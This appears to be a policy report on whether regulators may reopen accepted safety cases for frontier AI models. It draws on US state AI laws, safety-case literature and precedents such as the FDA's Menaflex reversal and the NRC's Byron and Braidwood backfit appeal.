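# Accepted safety cases: when a regulator may reopen the evidence, and what rule would suit frontier AI

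## What a regulator decides when it accepts a safety case

After a regulator accepts a company's case that an AI model is safe enough to release, may the regulator demand and check the test data behind that case? The same question comes up with medical implants, nuclear plants, drugs and oil platforms, whose makers and operators have filed safety documents with regulators for decades.

In this report, a safety submission is the set of documents that a developer files to show that its product is safe enough. An acceptance is the regulator's decision that the submission is sufficient, whether it is called an approval, clearance or certification. Finality is a rule that limits the regulator's freedom to revisit an acceptance. Reopening means examining an accepted submission again, whether or not the regulator then withdraws the acceptance. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose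 AI models, and several laws define them by the amount of computing used to train them.

### The law in December 2026

No statute in force appears to bar a regulator from re-examining a frontier developer's evidence. In the United States, this is mostly because frontier AI laws do not yet have regulators accept such evidence, so no acceptance could become final.

Three states have passed frontier safety laws, but only California's SB 53 is in effect. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks (company-wide plans for managing severe risks), report specified incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new state office that can write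 rules under the New York act. The law firm Akerman observed in June 2026 that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, but an auditor's report does not amount to acceptance by a regulator.

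California's newer SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, comes a little closer. The state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to hire an IVO, disclaims any state endorsement of a model, and does not limit what a public authority may examine later. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that a companion law makes auditors keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so the evidence should still be available if a case is reopened. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two authors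 was reworking it in November. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a developer who follows a recognised standard complies, but the data remain open to inspection.

Even when no rule bars an agency from demanding test data, the agency needs legal authority to do so, and a law that only requires publication may not supply it. California may go further. An executive order of September 2026 called for recommendations on having IVOs verify frontier developers' frameworks and risk assessments. If a state makes release depend on such a check, it will have to decide how final the result is.

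### One safety case, read two ways

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments (why the system meets the objectives), evidence (why anyone should believe the arguments) and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A list of the tests that a developer ran is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why those tests are enough.

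Their own sketch concerns a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. It relies on what they call an inability argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below certain red lines. Here is one strand of such a case, with invented numbers:

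- **Claim:** the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own.
- **Argument:** such an attack takes skills that a set of 50 test tasks measures, and a model that solves fewer than ten of the tasks lacks those skills.
- **Evidence:** an evaluation report in which the model solved four.

Facial review checks that the submission is complete and coherent, without testing its methods and data. It can catch a good deal. The reviewer may notice that the developer tested an earlier version of the model than the one it wants to release, or that the report has no evaluation script attached. Anyone who knows the form of a safety case can also spot a claim with no argument linking it to the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found this fault in a published template for AI safety cases, where a claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack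 rested directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence established the claim.

In a substantive review, the reviewer checks the methods, data and reasoning themselves. Suppose the reviewer obtains the full records of the 50 attempts and finds that in twelve of the 46 failures, the test machine lost its connection before the model had finished. The true score could be as high as 16, well over the red line, but a facial reviewer would see only the reported "four out of 50" and have no reason to doubt it. A substantive review also checks the red line itself. Security experts with access to the tasks need to judge whether a model that solves nine of them really lacks the skills for an attack, because a written argument alone cannot establish this.

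The numerical objective widens the gap. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, *T* years without an event rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T* per year. Confirming a rate below one in ten million per year by observation alone would take about 30 million years without an event. No developer can have such evidence, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the argument from a modest set of tests to a very small probability, and facial review does not test that argument.

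A regulator that accepts a safety case after facial review therefore decides only that the case would show the model to be safe enough if its data and methods were sound. Only substantive review checks whether they are sound, and only as far as the reviewer looked. Safety engineers call cases that nobody tests "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for confirmatory exercises that rubber-stamp an argument.

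Feakins and colleagues also dispute that a safety case could be finished at release. In older industries, engineers maintain the case from early design to decommissioning, and Feakins and colleagues fault the AI literature for building cases mainly around the decision to deploy. They disagree with another group of AI researchers who read British military standards as asking for a single compelling case, after which testing can stop. If Feakins and colleagues are right about the tradition, treating a safety case as final fits poorly with how safety cases are meant to be used. A legislature could still make one legally final, even if engineers keep revising it.

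### Three things an acceptance can limit

Suppose the regulator accepted the cyberattack case above after facial review, and a former employee now reports the lost connections. This raises three separate questions. The first is whether the regulator has the power to inspect, meaning legal authority to demand the records of the 50 attempts and test them. The second is whether it has the power to withdraw, meaning authority to revoke, suspend or add conditions to the acceptance once it has seen the records. The third is whether the acceptance protects the developer in court if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital and the hospital argues that the developer was careless.

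A rule can limit any one of these without limiting the others, because they are different acts by different people, often under different statutes. A legislature might let inspectors see everything but require a ground for reopening, such as new evidence or a false statement, before the agency may revoke. Or it might let the agency revoke for false statements but give it no authority to demand the data that would expose them. The second arrangement may protect the developer better, although it seems to leave the decision more open.

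The history of SB 813 shows that certification's effect in court is separate from the certifier's power to withdraw it. The first AI version of the bill, from 2025, let private bodies certify models. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the injured person proves the rest of it. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". A later draft reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care until the injured person showed otherwise. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit. Both drafts also required the certifying body to decertify models that fell short of its requirements. Under the 2025 version, however, decertifying a model would not have removed the developer's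 defence against claims for injuries that occurred while the model was certified.

### Why make an acceptance final, and why not

The case for finality begins with reliance, meaning what a developer or its customers have spent or committed because they trusted an acceptance. A hospital group that builds its records system around an accepted model cannot easily undo that. The developer has also spent heavily, much of it on the submission. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the experiments done before the decision. Once the developer has paid for them, its bargaining position is weak. The regulator can keep asking for more studies, and the developer will pay almost anything short of the product's whole value to stay on the market. A developer that foresees this may test less at the outset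 or launch in another country. On this argument, finality serves safety by giving developers a reason to pay for expensive testing.

Staff time is also scarce. Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases among the unmet challenges for developers and regulators. A qualified reviewer who spends a week on last year's model has a week less for the next one, which is probably more capable. A government that dislikes a company, or wants a favour from it, can also put pressure on an agency that may reopen any file at will. If the law requires grounds for reopening a file, the agency's staff can cite that requirement when they refuse.

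The most obvious reason to reopen a safety case is that reviewers make mistakes. A mistaken acceptance can do harm for as long as the product stays in use, whereas the burden of a second review is limited. Concealment is an even stronger reason. The developer nearly always knows more than the regulator; even in drug trials, Carpenter notes, the company sometimes has access to parts of the trial records that the regulator lacks. If the regulator cannot reopen the evidence after acceptance, a developer with a bad result has a strong incentive to hide it until then. A developer that won acceptance by deceit cannot fairly object that it relied on that acceptance, though customers who did not know of the deceit still can.

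New science or a changed product can call an accepted case into question even when nobody has done anything wrong. A test that every expert trusted may turn out to miss something important. An AI model can also change after release, as users find better ways to prompt it and engineers connect it to new tools or train it further. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for such changes, which covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling and a stated amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. This takes away nothing the regulator granted, because the acceptance covered the model only within the buffer. New science is a more contentious reason to reopen a case, since new papers appear every week, and if each of them could unsettle an acceptance, no acceptance would be worth relying on. The dispute is over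 whether the developer should bear the burden of later discoveries, which may mean testing again or withdrawing the product, or the public should carry a risk that nobody knew about when the regulator accepted the case.

Most of the arguments for finality apply to withdrawal and changes in the standard, and much less to inspection. A hospital loses little when an agency reads a model's old test records, but a great deal when the agency switches the model off. Still, inspection uses the same scarce staff, a hostile government can use it to harass, and news of an inquiry may frighten customers away before anyone has found a fault.

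### Why approval of AI models is in dispute at all

Most people have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind as the model. The psychologist Gary Marcus urged Congress to create an FDA-like regime for AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has proposed similar licensing. Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, examined the analogy in a preliminary draft of January 2024. He defines approval regulation as requiring a firm to experiment on a new product before marketing it and using the resulting data to decide whether the firm may sell it, which excludes licences that require only a fee and a form.

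Carpenter finds several ways in which frontier AI fits this approach poorly. A drug is one identifiable molecule, whereas outsiders can cheaply adapt an AI model into many variants, and it is unclear which count as new products. If every variant counts, the regulator can give each one less attention and misses more dangers, but if few count, dangerous variants escape review. The regulator can also usually tell that a drug trial is taking place, but a laboratory can train and test a model without outsiders knowing.

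Carpenter's deepest objection concerns the harms themselves. In a simple insurance model, total harm up to time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ, where *n* is the number of harmful events so far and each *Y* is the harm from one event. Expected harm is then the expected number of events times the average harm per event. For liver damage from a drug, both can be estimated from a century of medical records. For AI, Carpenter argues, nobody can yet list the events, let alone estimate the harm from each, and the worst future harm may exceed anything on record. This affects how final an acceptance can be, because an AI regulator may accept a case that omits the most important danger, whereas a drug regulator can check a submission against a fairly settled list of what might go wrong.

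Carpenter allows that approval of AI may still be possible, because training at the frontier is so expensive that a few large firms may dominate it, and a regulator can watch a few large firms. He suggests that governments could begin by requiring registration and incident reports and learn from those. He also stresses that a drug regulator can still act after approval by demanding new warnings, requiring further studies or taking the drug off the market. But companies often do not deliver the further studies. By one count he cites, companies made 85 commitments to conduct such studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later. An AI regulator that accepted a thin safety case on a promise of later testing would need some way to act if the developer did not do the tests.

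## The Menaflex knee implant: an agency that tried to take back its clearance

In December 2008 the FDA cleared a knee implant called the Menaflex, although the staff who reviewed it had recommended refusal. In October 2010 the agency announced that the clearance had been a mistake, and in March 2011 it ordered the implant off the market. The manufacturer sued, and in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the FDA because the agency had used the wrong procedure.

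### Two refusals and a clearance

The Menaflex is a crescent-shaped mesh of cow collagen. Surgeons cut damaged tissue out of the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee, and implant the mesh there. New tissue is supposed to grow into it.

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, where the maker must show through clinical research that it is safe and effective. Most makers avoid this by filing a shorter submission, called a 510(k), which argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on sale in a lower class. Reviewers can look beyond the submission and ask for clinical data, but they are deciding whether the new device is enough like the old one.

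ReGen Biologics, the manufacturer, began a randomised trial in the 1990s that compared the implant with the usual operation, which only removes the damaged tissue. FDA staff concluded that the early results did not show the implant to be effective compared with that operation. ReGen started a full Class III application in 2004, withdrew it and switched to the 510(k) route, which had become more promising because the FDA had meanwhile cleared other companies' surgical meshes for the shoulder, the spine and elsewhere. The FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal investigation, calls this "predicate creep", in which small differences add up over successive clearances until the newest device has little in common with the first.

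The FDA refused ReGen's first two submissions, in 2006 and 2007. During the second review, the staff believed that ReGen had more trial data than it had filed. ReGen refused to hand over the full data, arguing that it was irrelevant to equivalence, and the staff gave in because the FDA had only limited authority to demand full data in a 510(k) review. In the data the staff had, implant patients had on average 73% of their meniscal tissue a year after surgery, compared with an assumed 50% for patients without the implant, but the FDA found no clinical benefit from the extra tissue.

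Four members of Congress from New Jersey, ReGen's home state, then wrote to the FDA's Commissioner. ReGen's representatives met the Commissioner and Daniel Schultz, the head of the FDA's device centre, who told them they could file a revised submission. The staff reviewed this third submission and again recommended refusal. Schultz consulted an outside panel of experts, which found the implant as safe and effective as its predicates, and he cleared it.

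A few months later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that political pressure had skewed the review, and a group of FDA employees complained to President Obama. The FDA's investigators found that the agency had failed to respond properly to outside pressure, had excluded some people from the scientific debate and had relied too heavily on the panel. Senior officials had also recorded their reasons so poorly that the agency could hardly rebut the suggestion that lobbying had swayed them. The investigators did not find that anyone had corrupted the review, but they recommended re-evaluating the science. BioCentury's *FDA to reevaluate Menaflex approval process* (2009) reported that the implant stayed on the market in the meantime.

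A new team of reviewers found no equivalence. A second outside panel generally considered the implant safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. The FDA said it was withdrawing the clearance because the predicates only repaired or reinforced damaged tissue, whereas the Menaflex was meant to grow new tissue in place of what a surgeon had removed (quoted in MedCity News, *FDA wrong to clear ReGen Biologics knee implant*, 2010). ReGen's chief executive replied that about 3,000 patients in Europe had received the implant over nearly ten years without a single safety issue (Healio, 2010). ReGen later went bankrupt, and its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, continued the lawsuit.

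The FDA reviewed the original file again and decided it had been wrong to clear the device. It did not claim to have new evidence or accuse ReGen of lying. Developers have more reason to fear this kind of reversal than any other ground for reopening an acceptance, because nothing they do can rule it out.

### Why the FDA lost

The device statute did not expressly let the FDA take back an equivalence decision, so the agency relied on a power that American courts usually infer when a statute is silent. Under this principle, an agency that Congress has authorised to decide something can also reconsider its decision within a reasonable time. FDA Law Blog's *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority* (2014) recounts that a district court accepted this argument in 2013 and held that the FDA had acted soon enough.

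On appeal, Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a two-judge majority. He agreed that agencies generally have this implied power. But courts infer it from what Congress probably wanted, and they do not infer it when Congress has written its own procedure for correcting the same mistake. Congress had done so here. The statute let the FDA move a device to another class "based on new information", but only by regulation, so the agency had to publish a proposal and consider public comments first.

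The FDA answered that it had only withdrawn a finding of equivalence, which was a separate question from classification, and that the return to Class III followed automatically. Kavanaugh thought this counted against the agency, because it made withdrawing equivalence reclassification in effect. An agency that could do this without public comment would often have no reason to use the statutory procedure. The FDA had also conceded that it could have used that procedure for the Menaflex. The majority found this decisive and held that the agency could not rely on an implied power instead.

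As a fallback, the agency argued that it should keep its implied power if misconduct tainted the original decision, even where Congress has written a procedure. The majority declined to decide whether such an exception exists. It held that any exception would require a clear legal or ethical violation, and that lobbying by members of Congress was not one. Nobody at the FDA, at ReGen or in Congress had faced discipline over the review, which the majority took as a sign that nothing that serious had happened.

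### The fuel case behind the ruling

The majority relied on the D.C. Circuit's *American Methyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1984), which concerned Petrocoal, a blend of petrol and methanol. New fuels needed a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to be satisfied that the fuel would not damage cars' emission controls. American Methyl obtained its waiver in September 1981 and spent nearly a million dollars in all on developing and marketing Petrocoal. In 1983 an association of car makers sent the EPA new data suggesting that the fuel made cars exceed the limits on fuel vapour. The EPA proposed to revoke the waiver in March 1984, nearly two and a half years after granting it, and American Methyl said its sales had almost stopped within months.

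The Clean Air Act's waiver provision did not mention revocation, but section 211(c) of the Act let the EPA restrict or ban any fuel already on sale. To do so, the agency had to weigh the scientific and economic evidence and make formal findings against the fuel. The EPA wanted to revoke the waiver instead, which would have required American Methyl to prove again that Petrocoal deserved it. The court held that the EPA had to use section 211(c).

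Part of the court's reasoning was an unusually strong version of the argument from reliance. A manufacturer might never invest in a cleaner fuel if it could lose its waiver at any time, on any evidence and under no fixed procedure. The court also expected the rule to improve first decisions, since an agency that cannot easily undo a waiver has reason to study the application properly. The Menaflex case casts some doubt on this, because the FDA refused the device twice, consulted outside experts on the third attempt, and still made a decision it later disowned.

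American Methyl won its case but still lost its waiver. The car makers had also petitioned the court directly in December 1981, and in 1985 the D.C. Circuit vacated the waiver, finding that the EPA had acted arbitrarily in granting it. Even if an agency's power to reopen an acceptance is limited, rivals and other affected parties can still challenge the acceptance in court if they file in time.

### The dissent

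Judge Cornelia Pillard read the device statute differently. She concluded that Congress wrote the reclassification procedure for a different kind of decision, one that had itself gone through public comment. The procedure applies to "new information", and the FDA had none. It also refers to expert panels, which the statute makes part of a full classification but does not require for a 510(k) decision. At the time, it expressly described only moves to a less strict class; Congress added moves into Class III in 2012, too late for this case. The FDA's practice supported her reading. The agency told the court that it had taken back about 50 equivalence decisions since the programme began and had never used the reclassification procedure to do so.

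She objected more broadly that the majority had made mistakes harder to correct than to make. She cited an estimate that a 510(k) review takes about 20 hours and a full approval about 1,200. Decisions made that quickly, without public comment, will often be wrong, and the majority now required public comment to undo them. The errors also spread, because every cleared device can serve as a predicate for later ones. By September 2009 the FDA's device centre had already received a submission that cited the Menaflex as a predicate.

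On policy, Pillard's argument is more convincing than Kavanaugh's. Kavanaugh defended public comment because it prevents mistakes and treats companies fairly, but if it prevents mistakes, it would have done the most good before the clearance. His fairness argument is stronger, because ReGen had a product on the market and a comment period would have let outsiders defend it before the FDA acted. On the law, the FDA badly weakened its case by conceding that it could have used Congress's procedure, which made it hard to explain why it had not.

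### What the FDA could still do

The ruling closed one route to withdrawing the clearance, and the majority described its practical effect as "limited but important". The FDA could still reclassify the implant after public comment, or in some urgent cases without it. The majority found no fault with the FDA for investigating itself, appointing new reviewers or convening a second panel, and it sent the case back for the agency to start again.

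Pillard noted that the FDA had long read the statute's requirement of "new information" to include a fresh evaluation of old information. On that reading, the agency could change its mind without finding a new fact, and Ivy had won a slower procedure in which it would get a hearing. Some lawyers thought the decision had broader significance. A commentary on JD Supra suggested that courts might be growing more willing to hear challenges when the FDA strains its authority.

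Before the clearance, ReGen had exploited the weakness of the FDA's power to inspect by withholding part of its trial data. The judgment did not change the FDA's power to demand those records.

An AI statute that sets out a careful procedure for withdrawing an acceptance can leave the regulator with less power than one that doesn't mention withdrawal. In the earlier example, the model's test machine lost its connection in twelve of the recorded failures. If the statute says only that the regulator may withdraw an acceptance after public comment, a court that follows *Ivy Sports* may well refuse to infer a power to suspend that model the same week. Lawmakers who want the regulator to have both powers should write both into the statute. They should also say what happens when the developer deceived the regulator, since the D.C. Circuit left that question open.

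### When a statute does not settle the matter

A developer that cannot point to a procedure like the one in *Ivy Sports* might argue estoppel, the rule that stops someone from going back on their word after another person has reasonably relied on it and been harmed as a result. This argument often works between private parties but rarely works against the American government.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit care provider asked the insurer that handled its Medicare claims whether it could include certain costs. The insurer wrongly said yes, and the government later demanded the money back. The Supreme Court sided with the government because the provider had relied on spoken advice about rules it should have known, and stood to lose only money it should never have received. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government, but held that a claimant must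 at least meet the ordinary requirements, including real harm from the reliance.

*OPM v. Richmond* (1990) was harder on the individual. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked how much he could earn without losing it. A Navy employee gave him an out-of-date answer, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. The Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, and it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. Strictly, the holding covers only claims for public money, so a developer defending an acceptance would fall under *Heckler*. The developer could point to a formal decision, whereas the care provider in *Heckler* had only a conversation. But it would still be asking a court to keep a possibly dangerous product on sale because an official had made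 a mistake, and judges have been unwilling to let official errors deprive the public of the law's protection.

A developer has a better chance with the change-in-position doctrine, which covers how an agency must explain a change of policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the broadcasting regulator's decision to start penalising isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and must give good reasons for the new one, though it need not prove the new policy better than the old. It must explain more fully when it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

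The Court applied this test to safety evidence in 2025, in a case about flavoured e-cigarettes that Hall describes in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*. Makers needed the FDA's authorisation to sell new products and had to show that these served public health overall. The makers said the FDA had told them they would not need long or randomised studies and could choose which products to compare theirs with. In 2021 the FDA refused their applications, partly because they had not run such studies and had not compared sweet or fruit flavours with tobacco flavour. The makers also complained that the FDA had called their marketing plans essential and then never read them.

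All nine justices found that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence. Its guidance, meetings and speeches had been tentative, and the statute let the FDA decide what evidence was good enough. The FDA conceded that it had changed its position on marketing plans but argued that this did not affect the outcome, and the Court sent that question back to the lower court. The justices also took a narrow view of reliance. A company's belief that an agency will enforce the law leniently is not a serious reliance interest, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

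The e-cigarette makers had never received an authorisation, so they had less to lose than ReGen. An AI developer with an accepted safety case could say that the regulator had examined its 50 test tasks and found them adequate, which is a much firmer basis for reliance than a speech or a draft guideline. If the regulator later rejected those tasks, it would probably have to acknowledge the change, explain it and weigh what the developer had spent. It could then withdraw its acceptance, provided the statute gave it a way to do so. A regulator that only asked to see the old test records would arguably not have changed its position.

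English law can bind a public body to its promises more firmly than American law, through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The leading case is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1999. The health authority had persuaded Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, to move to a new care home by promising that she could live there for as long as she chose. It later decided to close the home to save money. The court ruled that breaking the promise was so unfair that it was an abuse of power. Under *Coughlan*, judges themselves weigh the unfairness against the public interest behind the change, whereas an American court would mostly ask whether the agency had explained its decision. A developer would need a clear and unqualified promise to rely on the doctrine, and a regulator that accepts a safety case seldom promises never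 to reopen it. The promise in *Coughlan* was also made to only a few people, and keeping it cost the authority only money. If keeping a promise to a developer meant leaving a dangerous model in use, the public interest in breaking it would be much stronger.

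## Byron and Braidwood: a nuclear regulator held to its earlier approvals

The FDA lost the Menaflex case because it had not used the procedure Congress wrote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has limited itself through its own rules. Under its backfit rule, it may re-examine a plant it has approved, but it must usually show that a change is worth the cost before requiring the owner to make it. In 2015 NRC staff tried to avoid that step at two Illinois power stations by declaring that approvals from 2001 and 2004 had been mistakes. The owner appealed, and in 2016 the agency's most senior staff official sided with the owner.

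### What the backfit rule requires

The eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new NRC rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. Many nuclear safety rules are broad principles, and staff guidance supplies the detail, so the NRC could demand much more of a plant without amending a rule. Because the definition covers changes that result from new interpretations, an owner can rely on the interpretation under which it obtained its licence.

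Before it imposes a backfit, the NRC must find that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost at that plant. Its written analysis includes the risk of a radioactive release, workers' radiation exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down to do the work, and whether added complexity would create new hazards.

The NRC can skip this analysis in three situations. The first is when the plant needs the change to give the public adequate protection, the basic level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act demands. The NRC must then order the change whatever it costs, and in an emergency it may act first and write down its reasons later. The second is when the NRC decides to redefine what level of protection is adequate. The third is when the plant does not comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or the owner's own written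 commitments. The NRC must still document why this exception applies, but it does not have to show a substantial safety gain.

Companies can contest the use of either exception. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes a dispute over a proposed requirement that plants be able to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors at once. The NRC removed the requirement after a commenter argued that a plant which meets existing rules is presumed safe enough, and that the NRC had not overcome this presumption.

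The NRC can still use a separate rule, section 50.54(f), to demand written answers under oath from a plant's owner. It must usually explain why the answers are worth the effort, but not when it is checking whether the plant complies with its existing licence.

### The valves

Byron and Braidwood have two reactors each. Water under high pressure carries heat away from the reactor core, and a tank called the pressuriser, which is partly full of steam, keeps the pressure steady. Each pressuriser has three spring-loaded safety valves that open when the pressure gets too high and then close again. The valves normally release steam, but if the emergency cooling pumps start by accident, they can fill the pressuriser with water, which the valves then have to release instead. If a valve then sticks open, the reactor loses coolant through it. A different kind of relief valve stuck open during the Three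 Mile Island accident in 1979.

The safety analysis for both stations treats an accidental pump start as a fairly common fault, which should at worst shut the reactor down. It also contains a rule that such a fault must not develop into a more serious accident by itself. A stuck valve would break that rule by turning the fault into a more serious accident.

Exelon's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) is one party's account of the Byron and Braidwood case, but it quotes the correspondence at length. In 2000 Commonwealth Edison, which then owned the stations, asked to run the reactors at higher power. NRC staff noticed that the pressuriser would fill with water, wrote that they had generally not accepted this, and asked the company to propose modifications. The company instead cited tests that the industry's Electric Power Research Institute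 (EPRI) had run on valves of this type. The valves had still closed after releasing water as cool as 530°F. The company expected less damage at Byron and Braidwood, where the water would be at least 590°F. It admitted that it could not promise the valves would operate stably while open, only that they would close.

The staff asked a second round of questions about the tests. In May 2001 they approved the power increase and found "reasonable assurance" that the valves would close. In 2003 Exelon, the new owner, asked to change the pressure at which the valves opened. The staff rejected Exelon's initial qualitative comparison as insufficient, obtained a calculation and approved the change in August 2004. This was a substantive review, because the staff had found the weak point in the submission, challenged it twice and asked for the supporting data.

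The NRC then became stricter. A notice to the industry in 2005 addressed faults of this kind, and a 2007 revision of the staff's review manual let a company assume that a valve would close after releasing water only if the valve was "qualified" to do so. During a review of a further power increase in 2011, staff concluded that nobody had shown the Byron and Braidwood valves to be qualified. The NRC's *Backfit Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, an internal memo of July 2014, found that the plants did not comply with their licensing documents. In October 2015 the agency told Exelon to bring them into compliance. It acknowledged that it had changed its position and that this was a backfit, but it relied on the compliance exception and did no cost analysis.

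A cost analysis would probably not have supported the staff's position. A later NRC study estimated that even a perfect fix would reduce the risk of core damage by at most 1.5 in ten million per year. If the fix cost $1 million at a reactor with 30 years left to run, it would have at most about a 1 in 220,000 chance of preventing core damage. It would pay for itself only if core damage did more than about $220 billion of harm.

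### Exelon's appeal

The director of the office that had imposed the backfit rejected Exelon's first appeal in May 2016. Both sides accepted the NRC's 1985 test for the compliance exception. The exception applies when an owner has failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an "omission or mistake of fact", and it does not cover a new interpretation of what compliance means. The director said that the standard was the rule against escalation, and that the mistake of fact was that the earlier reviewers had thought the valves were qualified for water when they were not.

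Exelon then appealed to the NRC's Executive Director for Operations, who heads the agency's staff. Exelon agreed that a common fault must not escalate, but said the dispute was about how to prove this. In 2001 the NRC had accepted the EPRI testing as proof. The staff now wanted documents showing that the valves met a code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Nobody had asked for those documents at the time. The staff also relied on the 2005 notice and the 2007 manual, which came after both approvals. At a public meeting on the first appeal, a member of the NRC's panel had agreed that the notice could not show a mistake in 2001. Exelon also warned that if a different reading by earlier staff counted as a mistake of fact, the NRC could use the exception to undo any approval that its current staff disliked.

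The Executive Director appointed a new panel, and the NRC has published a marked-up draft of its report. The panel found no evidence that the 2001 reviewers had thought the valves were certified under the ASME code. The reviewers had known what the EPRI tests covered and judged them good enough. They were among the agency's most experienced people, and the valve specialist they consulted knew more about these valves than anyone else at the NRC. The panel thought "qualified" had meant only that somebody had generally demonstrated that a valve could do the job.

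The panel then looked for the standard that Exelon had supposedly failed to meet. The 2015 decision relied on three assumptions: that a valve needs ASME documents for water, that a valve designed for steam will stick open if it releases water, and that a safety analysis must assume that one such valve fails. None of these was an established standard in 2001 or 2004, and the demand for ASME documents first appeared in the 2015 decision. According to the panel, the actual standard was that an owner need not assume a stuck valve if well-informed NRC engineers judged this sufficiently unlikely.

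One margin note in the draft may complicate this account. Its writer wanted to discuss a "new idea" that the 2001 reviewer had believed the NRC had already approved water release in this particular event. If that belief was false, the reviewer had made a mistake about the record, which is much closer to a mistake of fact than anything the director had identified.

The Executive Director granted the appeal on 15 September 2016. The NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) lists a 61-page panel report and a 48-page risk assessment among the decision papers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016), the Executive Director repeatedly acknowledged the technical concerns but decided the appeal on whether the staff had met the test for the exception. He did not need to find that the valves would work. The panel thought it prudent to avoid releasing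 water through them and noted that the staff could still try to justify the backfit in the ordinary way, or as necessary for adequate protection.

### When an approval was an error

Under the 1985 test, the NRC can treat an old approval as an error only if the plant did not meet a standard known at the time and the approval resulted from an omission or a wrong fact. Draft guidance from 2020 adds that the NRC must be able to say it would have refused approval had it known. If the first reviewers had the facts right and today's reviewers would weigh them differently, ask for more proof or read the standard more strictly, the NRC has only changed its opinion. It can still act on the new opinion, but must pass the cost test first.

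When new science prompts a regulator to demand more evidence, the demand can either enforce an existing rule or impose a new one. In 1988 the NRC learned that hot and cold water can form layers in a pipe connected to the pressuriser and put unexpected strain on the metal. Existing rules already required owners to show that the pipe would withstand repeated strain, but their calculations had left out this effect. The NRC treated its demand for new calculations as a matter of compliance, because the discovery had undermined the old proof. Some owners replied that the NRC was holding them to a newer edition of the engineering code than their licences required. They did the work voluntarily, which left the dispute unresolved.

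In the earlier AI example, the test machine lost its connection during twelve of the model's failures on the 50 hacking tasks. If the regulator did not know this when it accepted the case, it made a mistake of fact. It could then rely on an exception like the NRC's, as long as the limit of ten solved tasks was an established standard. But if the first reviewer saw the twelve failures and judged them harmless, a later reviewer who disagreed would only be changing the regulator's opinion. The same is true of a later reviewer who decides that 50 tasks are too few.

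So the approval is hardest to undo where the first reviewer noticed the weakness and accepted it. This gives a developer a good reason to disclose weaknesses, since the regulator can reopen what the developer hid much more easily than what it disclosed. It also means that an agency gives up more freedom when it reviews a submission thoroughly than when it only checks the paperwork.

The requirement of a known standard is more troubling for AI. At Byron and Braidwood, the panel found that the standard was, in effect, the judgment of well-informed engineers. An informed judgment can hardly violate that standard, even if it turns out to be wrong. Valve engineers had decades of tests and a published code but still lacked a settled rule for this case. Evaluators of frontier models have far fewer settled rules, so an AI regulator with a similar exception might seldom be able to show that a developer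 had broken one.

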